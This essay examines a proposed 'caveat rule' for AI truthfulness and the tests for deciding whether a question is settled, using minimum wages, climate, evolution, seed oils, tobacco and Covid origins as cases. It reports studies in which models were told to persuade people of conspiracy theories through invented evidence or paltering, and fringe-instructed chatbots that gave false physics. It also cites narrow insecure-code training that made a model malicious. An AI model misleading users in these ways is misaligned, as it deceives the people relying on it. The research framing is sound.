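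Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the system did not argue for the theory, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the system argued as instructed, it achieved 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 8 points, mostly through accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A system can palter by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false.

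The experiments did not vary hedges or caveats, so they do not show whether a caveat would have made the system less persuasive. The instruction restricted what the system could claim, whereas the caveat rule mainly restricts how firmly it can claim it. The results are better evidence about checking each statement for falsehood, which removed much of the effect but left a good deal of it. Hedged statements can be just as selective. "Some engineers have questioned the official account" is cautious and may well be true, but it can still help persuade someone of a conspiracy theory.

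The fourth experiment shows that the effect depends heavily on the model. The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

The closest thing to a test of the duty to state the consensus is the correction participants received after a conversation promoting a theory. The researchers told them the system had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted the specific false claims it had made. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Accurate information can therefore undo this kind of persuasion, at least when it comes immediately afterwards.

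But that correction was far stronger than a sentence about what experts think. Under the proposed duty, the same system would deliver both the caveat and the argument, so it could mention the consensus in one line and spend the rest of the conversation explaining why the experts are wrong. Many conspiracy theorists already treat experts this way. Steyvers and colleagues found effects of length, and Koehler found effects of opposing comments. Both findings suggest that the single line would lose much of its effect. Researchers could measure this by repeating the experiments with a consensus statement at the start of some conversations and at the end of others.

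There is no consensus on minimum wages for a system to state. A system could satisfy both the caveat rule and the added duty by hedging its conclusion and reporting that economists disagree, while citing only the studies that favour one side. *Truthful AI* proposes countering such cherry-picking by letting users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. If the system falsely answered "no", evaluators could judge that as a new statement and test it by giving people a day to study the evidence. This protects users who suspect that an answer is one-sided and think to ask. But in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose after a conversation with a system that was misleading them.

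## Tests for whether a question is settled

Evaluators must decide that a question is unsettled before they apply the caveat rule, and a mistake in that decision can make the verdict wrong. If they treat human-caused warming as unsettled, they will penalise accurate statements and accept false balance. If they treat the effect of minimum wages as settled, they will penalise people who have read the studies carefully and reached the other conclusion. Philosophers of education have long argued about how teachers should separate settled questions from unsettled ones, and computer scientists and Wikipedia's editors have devised their own tests.

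The tests are easier to compare on particular claims:

- A moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment.
- Human activity has caused most of the recent warming of the climate.
- Living things evolved by natural processes, without the help of an intelligent designer.
- Seed oils, such as sunflower and soybean oil, cause inflammation throughout the body.

### Counting people who disagree

Under the behavioural test, proposed by the philosopher of education Charles Bailey in 1971, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it, whatever the subject. Evaluators can easily collect evidence of disagreement from opinion polls or public arguments. Under this test, they would call all four claims contested.

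But it would also lead them to call almost everything else contested. Bertucio (2016) points out in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that the existence of Holocaust deniers would be enough to make the Holocaust a fit subject for classroom debate. In 2014, a California school assignment did ask eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was invented for gain.

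Anders and Shudak (2016) conclude in *Criteria for Controversy* that a controversy requires an actual dispute, but that a dispute alone is not enough. The caveat rule can apply without any dispute. For example, nobody argues about how many beetle species live in a particular unexplored valley, but evaluators couldn't settle the number, and a system that stated one without a caveat would be overconfident.

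Bailey's test also leaves open how many people must disagree, and which people count. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, address both gaps with a measure they call contention. It is the probability that two people picked at random from a given population hold conflicting views, rescaled so that the maximum is always 1. If each person holds at most one of k conflicting views, and gᵢ is the share of the population holding view i, then

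contention = k/(k − 1) × Σ 2gᵢgⱼ

where the sum runs over every pair of different views. With two views, held by shares a and b, this simplifies to 4ab.

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues applied their measure of contention to 2014 Pew Research Center surveys. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 98% said that humans and other living things have evolved over time. If the other 2% disagreed, contention was 4 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.08. Among American adults, 65% said that living things have evolved and 31% that they have always existed in their present form, for a contention of 0.81. The researchers conclude that controversy depends on the population. Climate change, for example, is controversial among American adults but not among scientists.

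The measure captures conflict but misses shared ignorance, a weakness that matters for the caveat rule. People with no opinion conflict with nobody, so if a share u of the population has none, contention is multiplied by (1 − u)². For example, contention over the 2016 American presidential election falls from 0.89 to 0.31 when the 41% of eligible voters who did not vote are included. Similarly, if every economist answered "I don't know" to a question about minimum wages, contention would be zero, even though the question would be entirely unsettled.

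### Whether a denial would be unreasonable

Robert Dearden rejected the behavioural test and in 1981 proposed what philosophers now call the epistemic test. Under this test, a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards of criticism and methods of checking that exist at a given time, so a controversial question can become settled as knowledge grows. For instance, people once had legitimate disputes about the far side of the Moon, some of which are now settled.

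Evaluators apply this test by examining the studies and arguments themselves. Competent economists interpret the same minimum wage studies differently without making obvious mistakes, so that question is open. Someone who denies that living things evolved has to reject the fossil record and much of genetics, so that question is settled however many people dispute it.

Michael Hand defended the test in 2008 on the grounds that education should teach people to think rationally. He argued that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, students will learn that consensus rather than evidence justifies a belief. An AI system that hedges on every publicly disputed matter might teach its users the same lesson.

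In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) accepts a version of the test but not this argument for it. Following the critics Warnick and Smith, Tillson notes that a mathematics teacher who sets a problem and withholds the answer doesn't lead anyone to think there is no answer. Hand had also argued that if reasonable people reject a belief, a teacher can instil it only by non-rational means. Tillson replies that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable.

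That reply helps with the caveat rule. The economists who put the chance of no job losses at 30% and 80% may both be reasonable. Evaluators who use the epistemic test should ask whether the evidence rules out reasonable denial of a claim, rather than whether it supports the claim. Evidence can support a claim about minimum wages quite well and still leave the question open.

Tillson applies the test only to what he calls momentous propositions, on which being misinformed does serious harm. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He thinks people who know this have a duty to say so, and that leaving it as an open question would be immoral. The claims about warming and seed oils arguably qualify too, since they affect what governments do and what people eat.

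Warnick and Smith prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states a view, gives the reasons and invites students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that if a teacher treats every subject this way, students will be as confident about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. The same objection applies to a chatbot that attaches one standard caveat to everything.

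The test has had other critics, and Hand's *Revisited* (2026) answers one group of them, who raise a "value worry". Bertucio objects that people no longer share standards for judging moral arguments, so whoever declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference. This objection has less force against the four claims here, which are all empirical, and Bertucio allows that Dearden's definition of reason is comparatively unproblematic for empirical questions.

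A more practical difficulty is that someone has to assess the evidence. Tillson points out that teachers cannot be experts at weighing evidence in every subject. The same is true of a panel that judges a chatbot's answers on subjects as different as economics and nutrition. Tillson proposes relying on the consensus of the relevant experts.

### What experts and reliable sources say

Anders and Shudak define a controversial question as one on which the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. To apply this test, evaluators need a list of experts, a precise question and a threshold, such as 90% agreement. They can then survey the experts without judging the studies themselves.

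How settled a question looks depends a good deal on its wording. The Clark Center regularly polls more than 80 economists through two panels. Since 2022, the questions for one of them, the *US Economic Experts Panel*, have distinguished a "substantial" effect, which is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, from a "measurable" one, whose direction is clear. An economist could agree that minimum wages have a measurable effect on employment but deny that it is substantial. On the US panel in 2013, 34% agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain.

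Expert agreement can also lag behind the evidence. Tillson observes that Darwin's theory may have divided scientists at first even though it already amounted to knowledge. If so, the question would have counted as unsettled in a survey at the time, and the caveat rule would have required a system to hedge the theory.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on credentials. They say evaluators can straightforwardly settle a question if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly, whether that takes a few minutes, several days or many years of training. Anyone can check which city is a country's capital, so that question counts as settled even when Dearden's children quarrel over it. The test also excludes people who hold strong views on warming without having studied it.

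Agreement among people who have studied a question thoroughly can be a misleading test, because people choose what to investigate. Those who spend years on astrology are mostly astrologers, so the claim that the stars shape our characters could count as uncontroversial. Evaluators could avoid this by paying randomly chosen people to study a question for a week and recording what they conclude. This might work for questions about seed oils, but it would not work for climate models, which take years to understand, so evaluators would still have to rely on specialists for those.

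Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent the significant views found in reliable published sources, in proportion to each view's prominence there. The policy explicitly tells them to disregard how common a view is among the public or among editors. A majority view gets most of the space, a significant minority view gets some, and the view of a tiny minority may get none outside an article about that view. This graded result suits a penalty band better than a plain "settled" or "unsettled" would.

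However, editors must first agree on which sources are reliable, and a 2018 poll about the BBC suggests this could be hard. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites the poll, in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC had a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it leaned left and 14% thought it leaned right. Academic journals may divide people less than broadcasters do, but a panel drawn from one side of politics could still choose a lopsided list of sources.

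### The four claims compared

The table shows the result of each test for the four claims. Verdicts without a figure are judgements based on the published evidence, and other evaluators might judge differently.

| Test | Minimum wages reduce employment | Humans caused most warming | Evolution without a designer | Seed oils cause inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people disagree | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |
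| Contention among US adults | No figure | 0.89 (2014) | 0.81 (2014) | No figure |
| Contention among experts or scientists | 0.44 (economists, 2013) | 0.32 (AAAS, 2014) | 0.08 (AAAS, 2014) | No figure |
| Denial is contrary to reason | Contested | Settled, true | Settled, true | Probably settled, false |
| Experts agree in surveys | Contested: 34% agree, 32% disagree (2013) | Settled: 98.7% agree (2019) | Settled: 98% accept evolution (2014) | No survey |
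| Thorough investigators agree | Contested | Settled, true | Settled, true | Probably settled, false |
| Weight in reliable sources | Contested | Settled, true | Settled, true | Settled, false |

The behavioural test gives a different result from most of the others on three of the four claims. An evaluator who used it would penalise the flat statement that humans caused most of the warming, while one who used expert surveys would pass that statement and could penalise "scientists are divided" as false balance. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises a scheme by a philosopher named Robertson that separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes solely among experts, and from "maximum" controversies, which have the features of both. Warming, evolution and seed oils are disputes between experts and the public, while minimum wages come close to a maximum controversy.

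The survey test gives no answer on whether seed oils cause inflammation, because there seems to be no survey of nutrition scientists on the question. Madras and colleagues simply treated the topic as contested in their audit. However, Johnson and Fritsche reviewed 15 trials in healthy people in 2012 and found virtually no evidence that linoleic acid, the main fatty acid in many seed oils, raises markers of inflammation. The claim that seed oils inflame the whole body therefore has little support. But evaluators could also fault the claim that "seed oils never cause inflammation in anyone", because it goes beyond those trials.

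The survey figures on evolution support the claim less strongly than they appear to. Pew asked whether living things have evolved, and some supporters of intelligent design accept that they have. The biochemist Michael Behe, for example, argues that natural selection cannot explain some structures in cells, but he accepts common ancestry and so would count among the 98%. The case that scientists reject intelligent design rests more on what they publish than on this poll.

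The contention figures for economists depend on how evaluators count people who take neither side. If evaluators left out the economists who neither agreed nor disagreed in 2013, contention would rise from 0.44 to almost 1. A survey reported by the John Locke Foundation (2019), a free-market think tank, is a clearer example. In that survey, 56% of economists expected a $15 minimum wage to reduce the number of adults in work, and 7% expected it to raise that number. If the other 37% had no view, contention was 0.16, which is lower than contention about climate change among scientists. If they all expected no effect, it was 0.82.

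In the same survey, 84% expected a negative effect on young people's employment and 3% expected a positive one. So economists can be divided about minimum wages in general but nearly agree about how a large rise would affect a particular group of workers. Evaluators should apply these tests to individual claims rather than whole topics. If they listed "minimum wages" as a contested topic, a system would have to hedge even about the effects of a minimum wage set at ten times the average wage.

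### Choosing the experts

A test based on an expert survey has to define who counts as an expert, because the result varies with the definition, even on the cause of global warming. Myers and colleagues surveyed earth scientists and reported in 2021 that 91% of the 2,780 who replied attributed warming mostly to human activity. Among 153 whom they had independently confirmed as climate experts, 98.7% did. Both results would pass a 90% threshold, but only the second would pass a 95% threshold.

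On minimum wages, the choice of source can change the answer. Macias (2026), in *AOC-backed $30 minimum wage plan could backfire in unexpected ways, experts warn*, reports a survey by the Employment Policies Institute that found broad scepticism among American economists about steep rises. The Economic Policy Institute's *Myths vs facts about the minimum wage* states that high-quality research finds no significant effect on employment. Both organisations have the initials EPI, but the Employment Policies Institute campaigns against large increases and has long had ties to the restaurant industry, while the Economic Policy Institute supports increases and receives money from trade unions.

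They also answer different questions. The 2026 survey concerned a federal minimum of up to $30 an hour, more than four times the current $7.25, so its results are weak evidence about moderate rises. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news outlet, the sample was about 0.5% of more than 35,000 American economists, or fewer than 200 people. It was 21% Democrats, 21% Republicans and 23% libertarians, and the outlet calls it unusually balanced. But that balance makes the sample representative only if economists as a whole divide in the same way.

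The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between rival experts. Evaluators could look for all five when judging a claim about minimum wages.

1. The experts' arguments. A layperson may not be able to follow the statistics, but can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections and whether the other has any reply.
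2. The number of other experts who agree with each side.
3. What independent authorities think of the experts' competence, including through degrees and professional posts.
4. The experts' interests and biases, such as who pays them.
5. Their track records.

Goldman considered track records especially promising because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted, even if they couldn't have calculated the date themselves. Predictions about the minimum wage are harder to check. Economists can be wrong about the effect of a given increase, but when employment changes afterwards, they disagree about what would have happened without the increase.

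Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts influence one another. Suppose an expert would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, one endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.73, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 0.88. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 0.73. Goldman argued that a thousand disciples of one guru add nothing to the guru's opinion. Tillson notes that strict independence would be too much to ask, since climate scientists collaborate, but that their agreement still counts if they would have spoken up on finding an error.

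Evidence of bias may be the easiest kind to use in the dispute between the two institutes. It is a reason to give both less weight and to prefer a panel that neither chose, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

Fringe science is a further difficulty, because its authors often have qualifications and write in the usual style. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues argue that scientists learn which papers to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, which language models lack. To show what can follow, they built two custom versions of ChatGPT using GPT-5.1. They gave one ten papers on gravitational waves and the other ten papers on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. All the papers came from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. They told the models to treat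 the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

Two physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe version scored between 0 and 2. Ordinary ChatGPT said, correctly, that the waves are ripples in spacetime and that the LIGO detectors first recorded them in 2015. The fringe version agreed that LIGO had recorded real signals but denied that they were ripples in spacetime. The team members who were not physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

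The team did not test members of the public, and the models gave fringe answers because they were instructed to. Ordinary ChatGPT mostly agreed with the physicists, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the dominance of mainstream science on the internet. Still, the demonstration weakens the first item on Goldman's list, because a layperson who judges experts by how well they argue can now meet a fluent, detailed defence of almost any position. A panel of AI evaluators would face a similar risk if somebody else controlled the documents it consulted.

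### How well evaluators agree

Even with an agreed test and a list of experts, evaluators may classify the same claim differently. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared the ratings of two professional fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both had rated only about one statement in ten, and their agreement on those statements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on intermediate ratings such as "Half True" and "Mostly False".

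A later comparison, by Lee, Xiong and colleagues in 2023, found much more agreement. They matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had rated and, after adjusting for minor differences in ratings, found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. This is compatible with Lim's result because the adjustment removes most of the disagreement that Lim measured. Fact-checkers rarely give the same claim opposite verdicts, but they often differ over how true it is. The caveat rule depends on these finer judgments, since evaluators must decide whether a claim is just inside or just outside what the evidence allows.

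Labels such as "controversial" are harder still. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues report that earlier researchers had difficulty getting annotators to agree on them, which is one reason they measured contention instead. High raw agreement can hide this problem when few claims are contested. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 claims as contested and give the same label to 86 of the 100. They would match on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.22, and only three claims are marked as contested by both.

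Dataset builders have often avoided asking annotators for an overall judgement. CLIMATE-FEVER, a 2020 collection of 1,535 claims about climate change, paired each claim with five sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. A claim counted as "disputed" if it had at least one supporting and one refuting sentence, as 154 claims did. The label depends on which five sentences the search returned, so one badly worded sentence can cause a settled claim to be labelled disputed.

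Conflicting sources do not reliably show that a question is open. *HealthContradict* (2025) draws on 130 questions about whether a treatment helps with a health problem. Experts gave each question an answer backed by scientific evidence, yet there were web pages supporting both sides. A system that hedged whenever its sources conflicted would hedge on questions that doctors can answer.

Newer datasets rely partly on AI systems for their labels. *ConflictScore* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle conflicting evidence, adapts some of its claims from an earlier set of controversial questions. One question became the claim "Infinite scrolling is a good web design technique." Two language models had judged which side each web page supported, and the creators kept only the pages on which the models agreed. They reported no figure for agreement among people. Discarding cases on which two judges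 disagree makes a dataset cleaner, but it probably removes many of the borderline cases that evaluators most need to practise on.

Labels from human experts can be unreliable too. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts reviewed 30 claims on which an AI fact-checker disagreed with the expert labels in an existing dataset, without knowing which verdict was the AI's. They sided with the AI on 28 claims and with the original label on 2. They could use search engines and language models, which may have biased them towards the AI's answers. The dataset also gives no reasons for its labels, so many of the conflicts were hard to resolve for certain. Evaluators who publish their reasons would let others find out whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from a different reading of the claim.

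Models may not be able to flag contested claims reliably. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested whether models could identify the Arabic comments that annotators had disagreed about labelling as sexist. It scored each model with F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that annotators had disputed with the share of disputed comments that the model flagged. Only 3 of 16 scores beat flagging every comment, and the models with those scores flagged far too many, in one case 56% of comments when annotators had disputed 25%. The best model ranked a disputed comment above an undisputed one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Factual claims may be easier, because sexism is partly a matter of values. But a claim's wording is probably an even weaker guide to whether experts dispute it, since "seed oils cause inflammation" and "smoking causes cancer" have the same form.

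Sometimes evaluators disagree about whether there is anything to correct. *CoVer* (2026) describes a dataset of social-media posts with conflicting notes about their accuracy. In a sample of the conflicts classified by hand, the most common kind (33%) was over whether the post needed a note at all.

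## When people dispute whether there is a dispute

The strongest objection to the caveat rule, raised by a commenter in the 2021 forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, is that people often disagree about whether a statement is controversial. A partisan may see the other side's disagreement as bad faith or hate speech. The commenter expected such partisans to reject the other side's claims even with caveats attached.

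A second-order dispute is a disagreement about whether a question is really open. For example, economists are divided over minimum wages, but the Economic Policy Institute treats the matter as settled. If evaluators fail an unqualified statement of the institute's view as overconfident, the institute can reply that the statement accurately summarises the good studies and that the evaluators gave too much weight to the bad ones.

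In steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. To apply the rule, evaluators need a verdict on whether the question is open.
2. People contest that verdict in the cases that matter most.
3. To reach the verdict, evaluators have to weigh the evidence, which is the task they hoped the rule would spare them.

If all of this is right, the rule only shifts the argument from what minimum wages do to what the studies have established, and the same people will be on each side.

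### How much of the objection holds

If the rule lets caveated claims pass only on open questions, evaluators must decide whether a question is open before they can score a caveated claim about it. The broader version from the flat-Earth example lets caveated claims pass on any subject, so evaluators can accept a caveated claim without making that decision, even if a rival partisan calls the claim dishonest.

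Evaluators still need to decide whether a dispute exists when they score claims stated without hedging. Failing all such claims would teach models to hedge everything, and passing them all would leave evaluators with no rule for judging them.

It is largely true that people contest the verdict in the most important cases. *Truthful AI* notes that the questions on which powerful interests want to influence evaluators overlap substantially with those on which the evidence is ambiguous. But people can also dispute whether a question is open when the evidence is not ambiguous, as they have with evolution. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, campaigned for American schools to "teach the controversy", and biologists replied that there was no scientific controversy to teach.

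When people argue about whether a question is settled, evaluators would do better to ask them what they believe the answer is, and work out from the replies how open the question is. Asking them whether it is settled would not resolve the argument. Suppose 40% of people are sure that minimum wages destroy jobs, 40% are sure that they don't, and 20% are unsure. If a pollster asks whether the question is settled, 80% will say yes, although they are evenly split on the answer.

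Evaluators still have to weigh the evidence, but only to decide whether a competent person could reasonably doubt the claim, which is easier than deciding whether it is true. Courts already separate these two questions. An American appeal judge reviewing a jury's verdict usually asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached it, and may uphold a verdict the judge would not have given.

However, judges can be wrong about what reasonable people could think. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court watched a video of a police car chase and ruled, eight to one, that no reasonable juror could deny that the fleeing driver had endangered the public. The legal scholars Kahan, Hoffman and Braman then showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but a substantial minority did not, and views varied with politics and cultural outlook.

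### When evaluators call a settled question open

In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. According to the statement, authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry spent the decades after 1954 funding research and promoting sympathetic scientists to keep up the appearance of a debate.

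The caveat rule is poorly suited to catching this strategy. A flat claim that "smoking is harmless" would fail, but the tobacco industry could instead say that the evidence was not conclusive, that experts differed and that more research was needed. If evaluators had ruled the question open, all of these statements would pass, while a doctor who said flatly that smoking causes lung cancer would be penalised for overconfidence.

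The caveats were also partly accurate at first. Several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1954, but some eminent statisticians, including R. A. Fisher, still doubted through the 1950s that smoking was the cause. By 1964, when a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the same caveats had become misleading. Evaluators who had fairly called the question open in 1954 would have needed to revisit their verdict, and the industry had a strong incentive to delay them.

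Evaluators can sometimes catch manufactured doubt by checking a caveat's claim about expert opinion. "The authorities do not agree" was false by the late 1960s if it meant medical opinion was evenly divided, but "Some scientists are not convinced" remained true, partly because the industry was paying some of them. Requiring such caveats to include how many experts disagreed and who funded them would have helped.

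The broader version of the rule protects a company that hires dissenters as well as a lone dissenter with good evidence, because their statements can use the same words. Under the band penalty described earlier, evaluators could penalise "the link is unproven" for expressing too little confidence, but only after ruling the question settled, and the industry was trying to prevent that ruling.

### When evaluators call an open question settled

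The origin of Covid-19 shows the opposite error, though less clearly than people on either side often suggest. On 8 February 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove more false claims about the disease and about vaccines. The announcement appears in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook kept updating as its policy changed. One of the banned claims was that the virus was man-made or manufactured. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, Facebook said it had consulted health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), which had "debunked" the claim.

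On 26 May 2021, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim. Rosen records that the company cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and further consultation with public health experts. The virus's origin was still unknown, but the question now looked more open to people with authority. The head of the WHO had said in March that all hypotheses remained on the table, and eighteen scientists had called for a proper investigation of both main theories in a letter to *Science* in May. On the day of Facebook's reversal, President Biden disclosed that two US intelligence agencies leaned towards an animal origin and one towards a laboratory accident, none with high confidence.

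Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, which is narrower than the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, since researchers can collect a natural virus and accidentally let it out. Associated Press (2021) described the ban as covering the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab", which readers could easily take to include an accident. The distinction matters because the evidence for the two claims differs. In August 2021, most US agencies still judged, though with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. Facebook's mistake was to treat the man-made claim as debunked when the best-informed judgements against it were tentative.

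Official opinion has since moved without reaching a conclusion. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026) quotes an intelligence memo of 17 January 2025 that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit. The FBI favoured a research-related incident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, still thought natural contact with an infected animal more likely. Hart's newsletter strongly favours the laboratory theory, but Hart reports the low confidence levels plainly and says that the intelligence community as a whole still considers both theories plausible. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China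 had not provided.

American intelligence agencies use "low confidence" to mean that their sources are thin or hard to interpret, not that a conclusion is improbable. The CIA considers an accident more likely than an animal origin but warns that new evidence could easily change its assessment. Officials blacked out that warning in the copy of the memo they released in June 2026, and a later release restored it. Anyone who relied on the earlier copy missed the warning, although the CIA had publicly stated its confidence level in January 2025.

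Also in June 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, published 67 records on the subject. Lyons-Weiler (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard Opened the Fauci Files*, reports that the office titled them "Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID", referring to Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious-disease institute during the pandemic. The office's title presents a laboratory origin as established. Lyons-Weiler has long argued for that origin and considers the release a vindication, but concedes that the records do not identify a first infected worker or show when and how an accident happened.

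### Scoring two sentences about the virus

Consider how evaluators might have scored two sentences over this period:

- Flat: "The pandemic began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan."
- Caveated: "The pandemic may have begun with a laboratory accident, though many virologists think the virus spread from animals."

Suppose readers take the flat sentence to mean a 99% chance of a laboratory accident and the caveated one to mean a 40% chance. The penalty is the squared distance from each probability to the range the evaluators consider reasonable. The ranges below are invented, because the agencies published no probabilities, but each fits the verdict in its row. The first row is based on a WHO mission to Wuhan, which called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" the day after Facebook announced its ban.

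| Date | Verdict the evaluators adopt | Reasonable range | Flat | Caveated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Settled, no accident (WHO mission) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| May 2021 | Open (US agencies divided) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| January 2025 | Open (US agencies divided) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Open (same agency judgements) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Settled, accident (title of Gabbard's release) | 0.95 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

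The caveated sentence was defensible at every date, but evaluators who thought the question settled would have penalised it. In 2021 they would have judged it too favourable to the laboratory theory, and in 2026 not favourable enough. Evaluators who thought the question open would have treated each sentence the same way at every date. The rule gave erratic results only when evaluators followed an authority that sounded more certain than the published evidence justified.

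Evaluators could decline to call an empirical question settled while the bodies that have studied it most closely report only low or moderate confidence. From May 2021, they could have applied this policy to the origin of COVID-19 without knowing where the virus came from. It would have been harder to apply in February 2021, because the WHO mission called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" without attaching a confidence level. A government that wants to close a question can also manipulate the policy by instructing its agencies to express high confidence.

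The penalty also depends on which agencies evaluators include. In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95% in 2020. If evaluators therefore extended the upper end of their range to 0.95, the penalty for the flat sentence would fall from 0.04 to 0.002, but they would have to do this without seeing the underlying evidence. The dispute over American records continues for a similar reason. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports a retired CIA officer's claim that intelligence reports on the subject remained readable after redaction, which undercuts the intelligence office's position that it cannot release more.

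Secrecy can keep a question open without making the evidence evenly balanced. According to a 2023 memo quoted by Hart, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would strengthen the case for an accident. The same memo reports that the National Intelligence Council planned no specific action on the first two gaps in its list. A good caveat would tell users that key evidence is missing, which is more informative than telling them that experts disagree.

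### Replies to the objection

Defenders of truthfulness standards replied in the forum that many of the questions people ask are uncontroversial, including science questions and "local" ones, such as whether a particular doctor has expertise in a specialty. AI systems made plenty of mistakes on those in 2021, so developers could improve them a great deal before reaching the disputed cases. This is a good reason to build truthfulness standards but a weak defence of the caveat rule, which exists for the disputed cases. Facebook's ban covered a tiny share of what people post, yet it became the standard example of platforms overreaching.

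Another participant doubted that bias would stay within the disputed cases. If evaluators train a system with a politically biased method, the participant argued, it may try to advance a political agenda instead of telling the truth. It could slant many apparently neutral answers to damage a person's reputation, or even put hidden weaknesses into software it writes for users. Nobody in the thread had evidence for this. Later, in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A lopsided verdict on minimum wages is much milder than insecure code, but their result shows that narrow training can have broad effects.

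People who distrust fact-checkers usually cite particular mistakes, such as those made during the pandemic, but any institution that issues thousands of verdicts will get some wrong. The defenders also wanted critics to look at the whole record, including the easy cases, and compare it with the alternatives, as people do with prediction markets. That comparison is fair, but a good overall record can hide failures on the hard cases, which are the ones that matter here. If a fact-checker issues 1,000 verdicts and gets all 950 easy ones right but only half of the 50 hard ones, no better than a coin toss, its accuracy is still 97.5%.

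Evaluators could publish a separate record of their "settled" verdicts, showing how many they later withdrew, after how long, and whether the mistakes tended to favour one political side. Facebook's withdrawal after 107 days would be one entry. A low withdrawal rate could mean either that the verdicts were sound or that the evaluators were stubborn, so somebody independent would have to re-examine a sample.

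Another reply is that evaluators in doubt should call a question open, because a wrong "open" does less harm than a wrong "false". This was probably the case for the question of the virus's origin. If evaluators think wrongly closing a question does three times as much harm as wrongly leaving it open, they should call it open until they are 75% sure it is settled. More generally, if wrongly closing a question does harm C and wrongly leaving it open does harm O, the threshold for calling it settled is C/(C + O).

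For tobacco, leaving the question open did more harm than closing it wrongly would have, because every year of apparent doubt helped to keep people smoking. If it did three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 25%, so evaluators should have treated the link as settled while they still had considerable doubts. Weighing the harms therefore doesn't justify a general preference for leaving questions open. Which error is worse depends on the subject, and partisans will dispute the harms as readily as the evidence.

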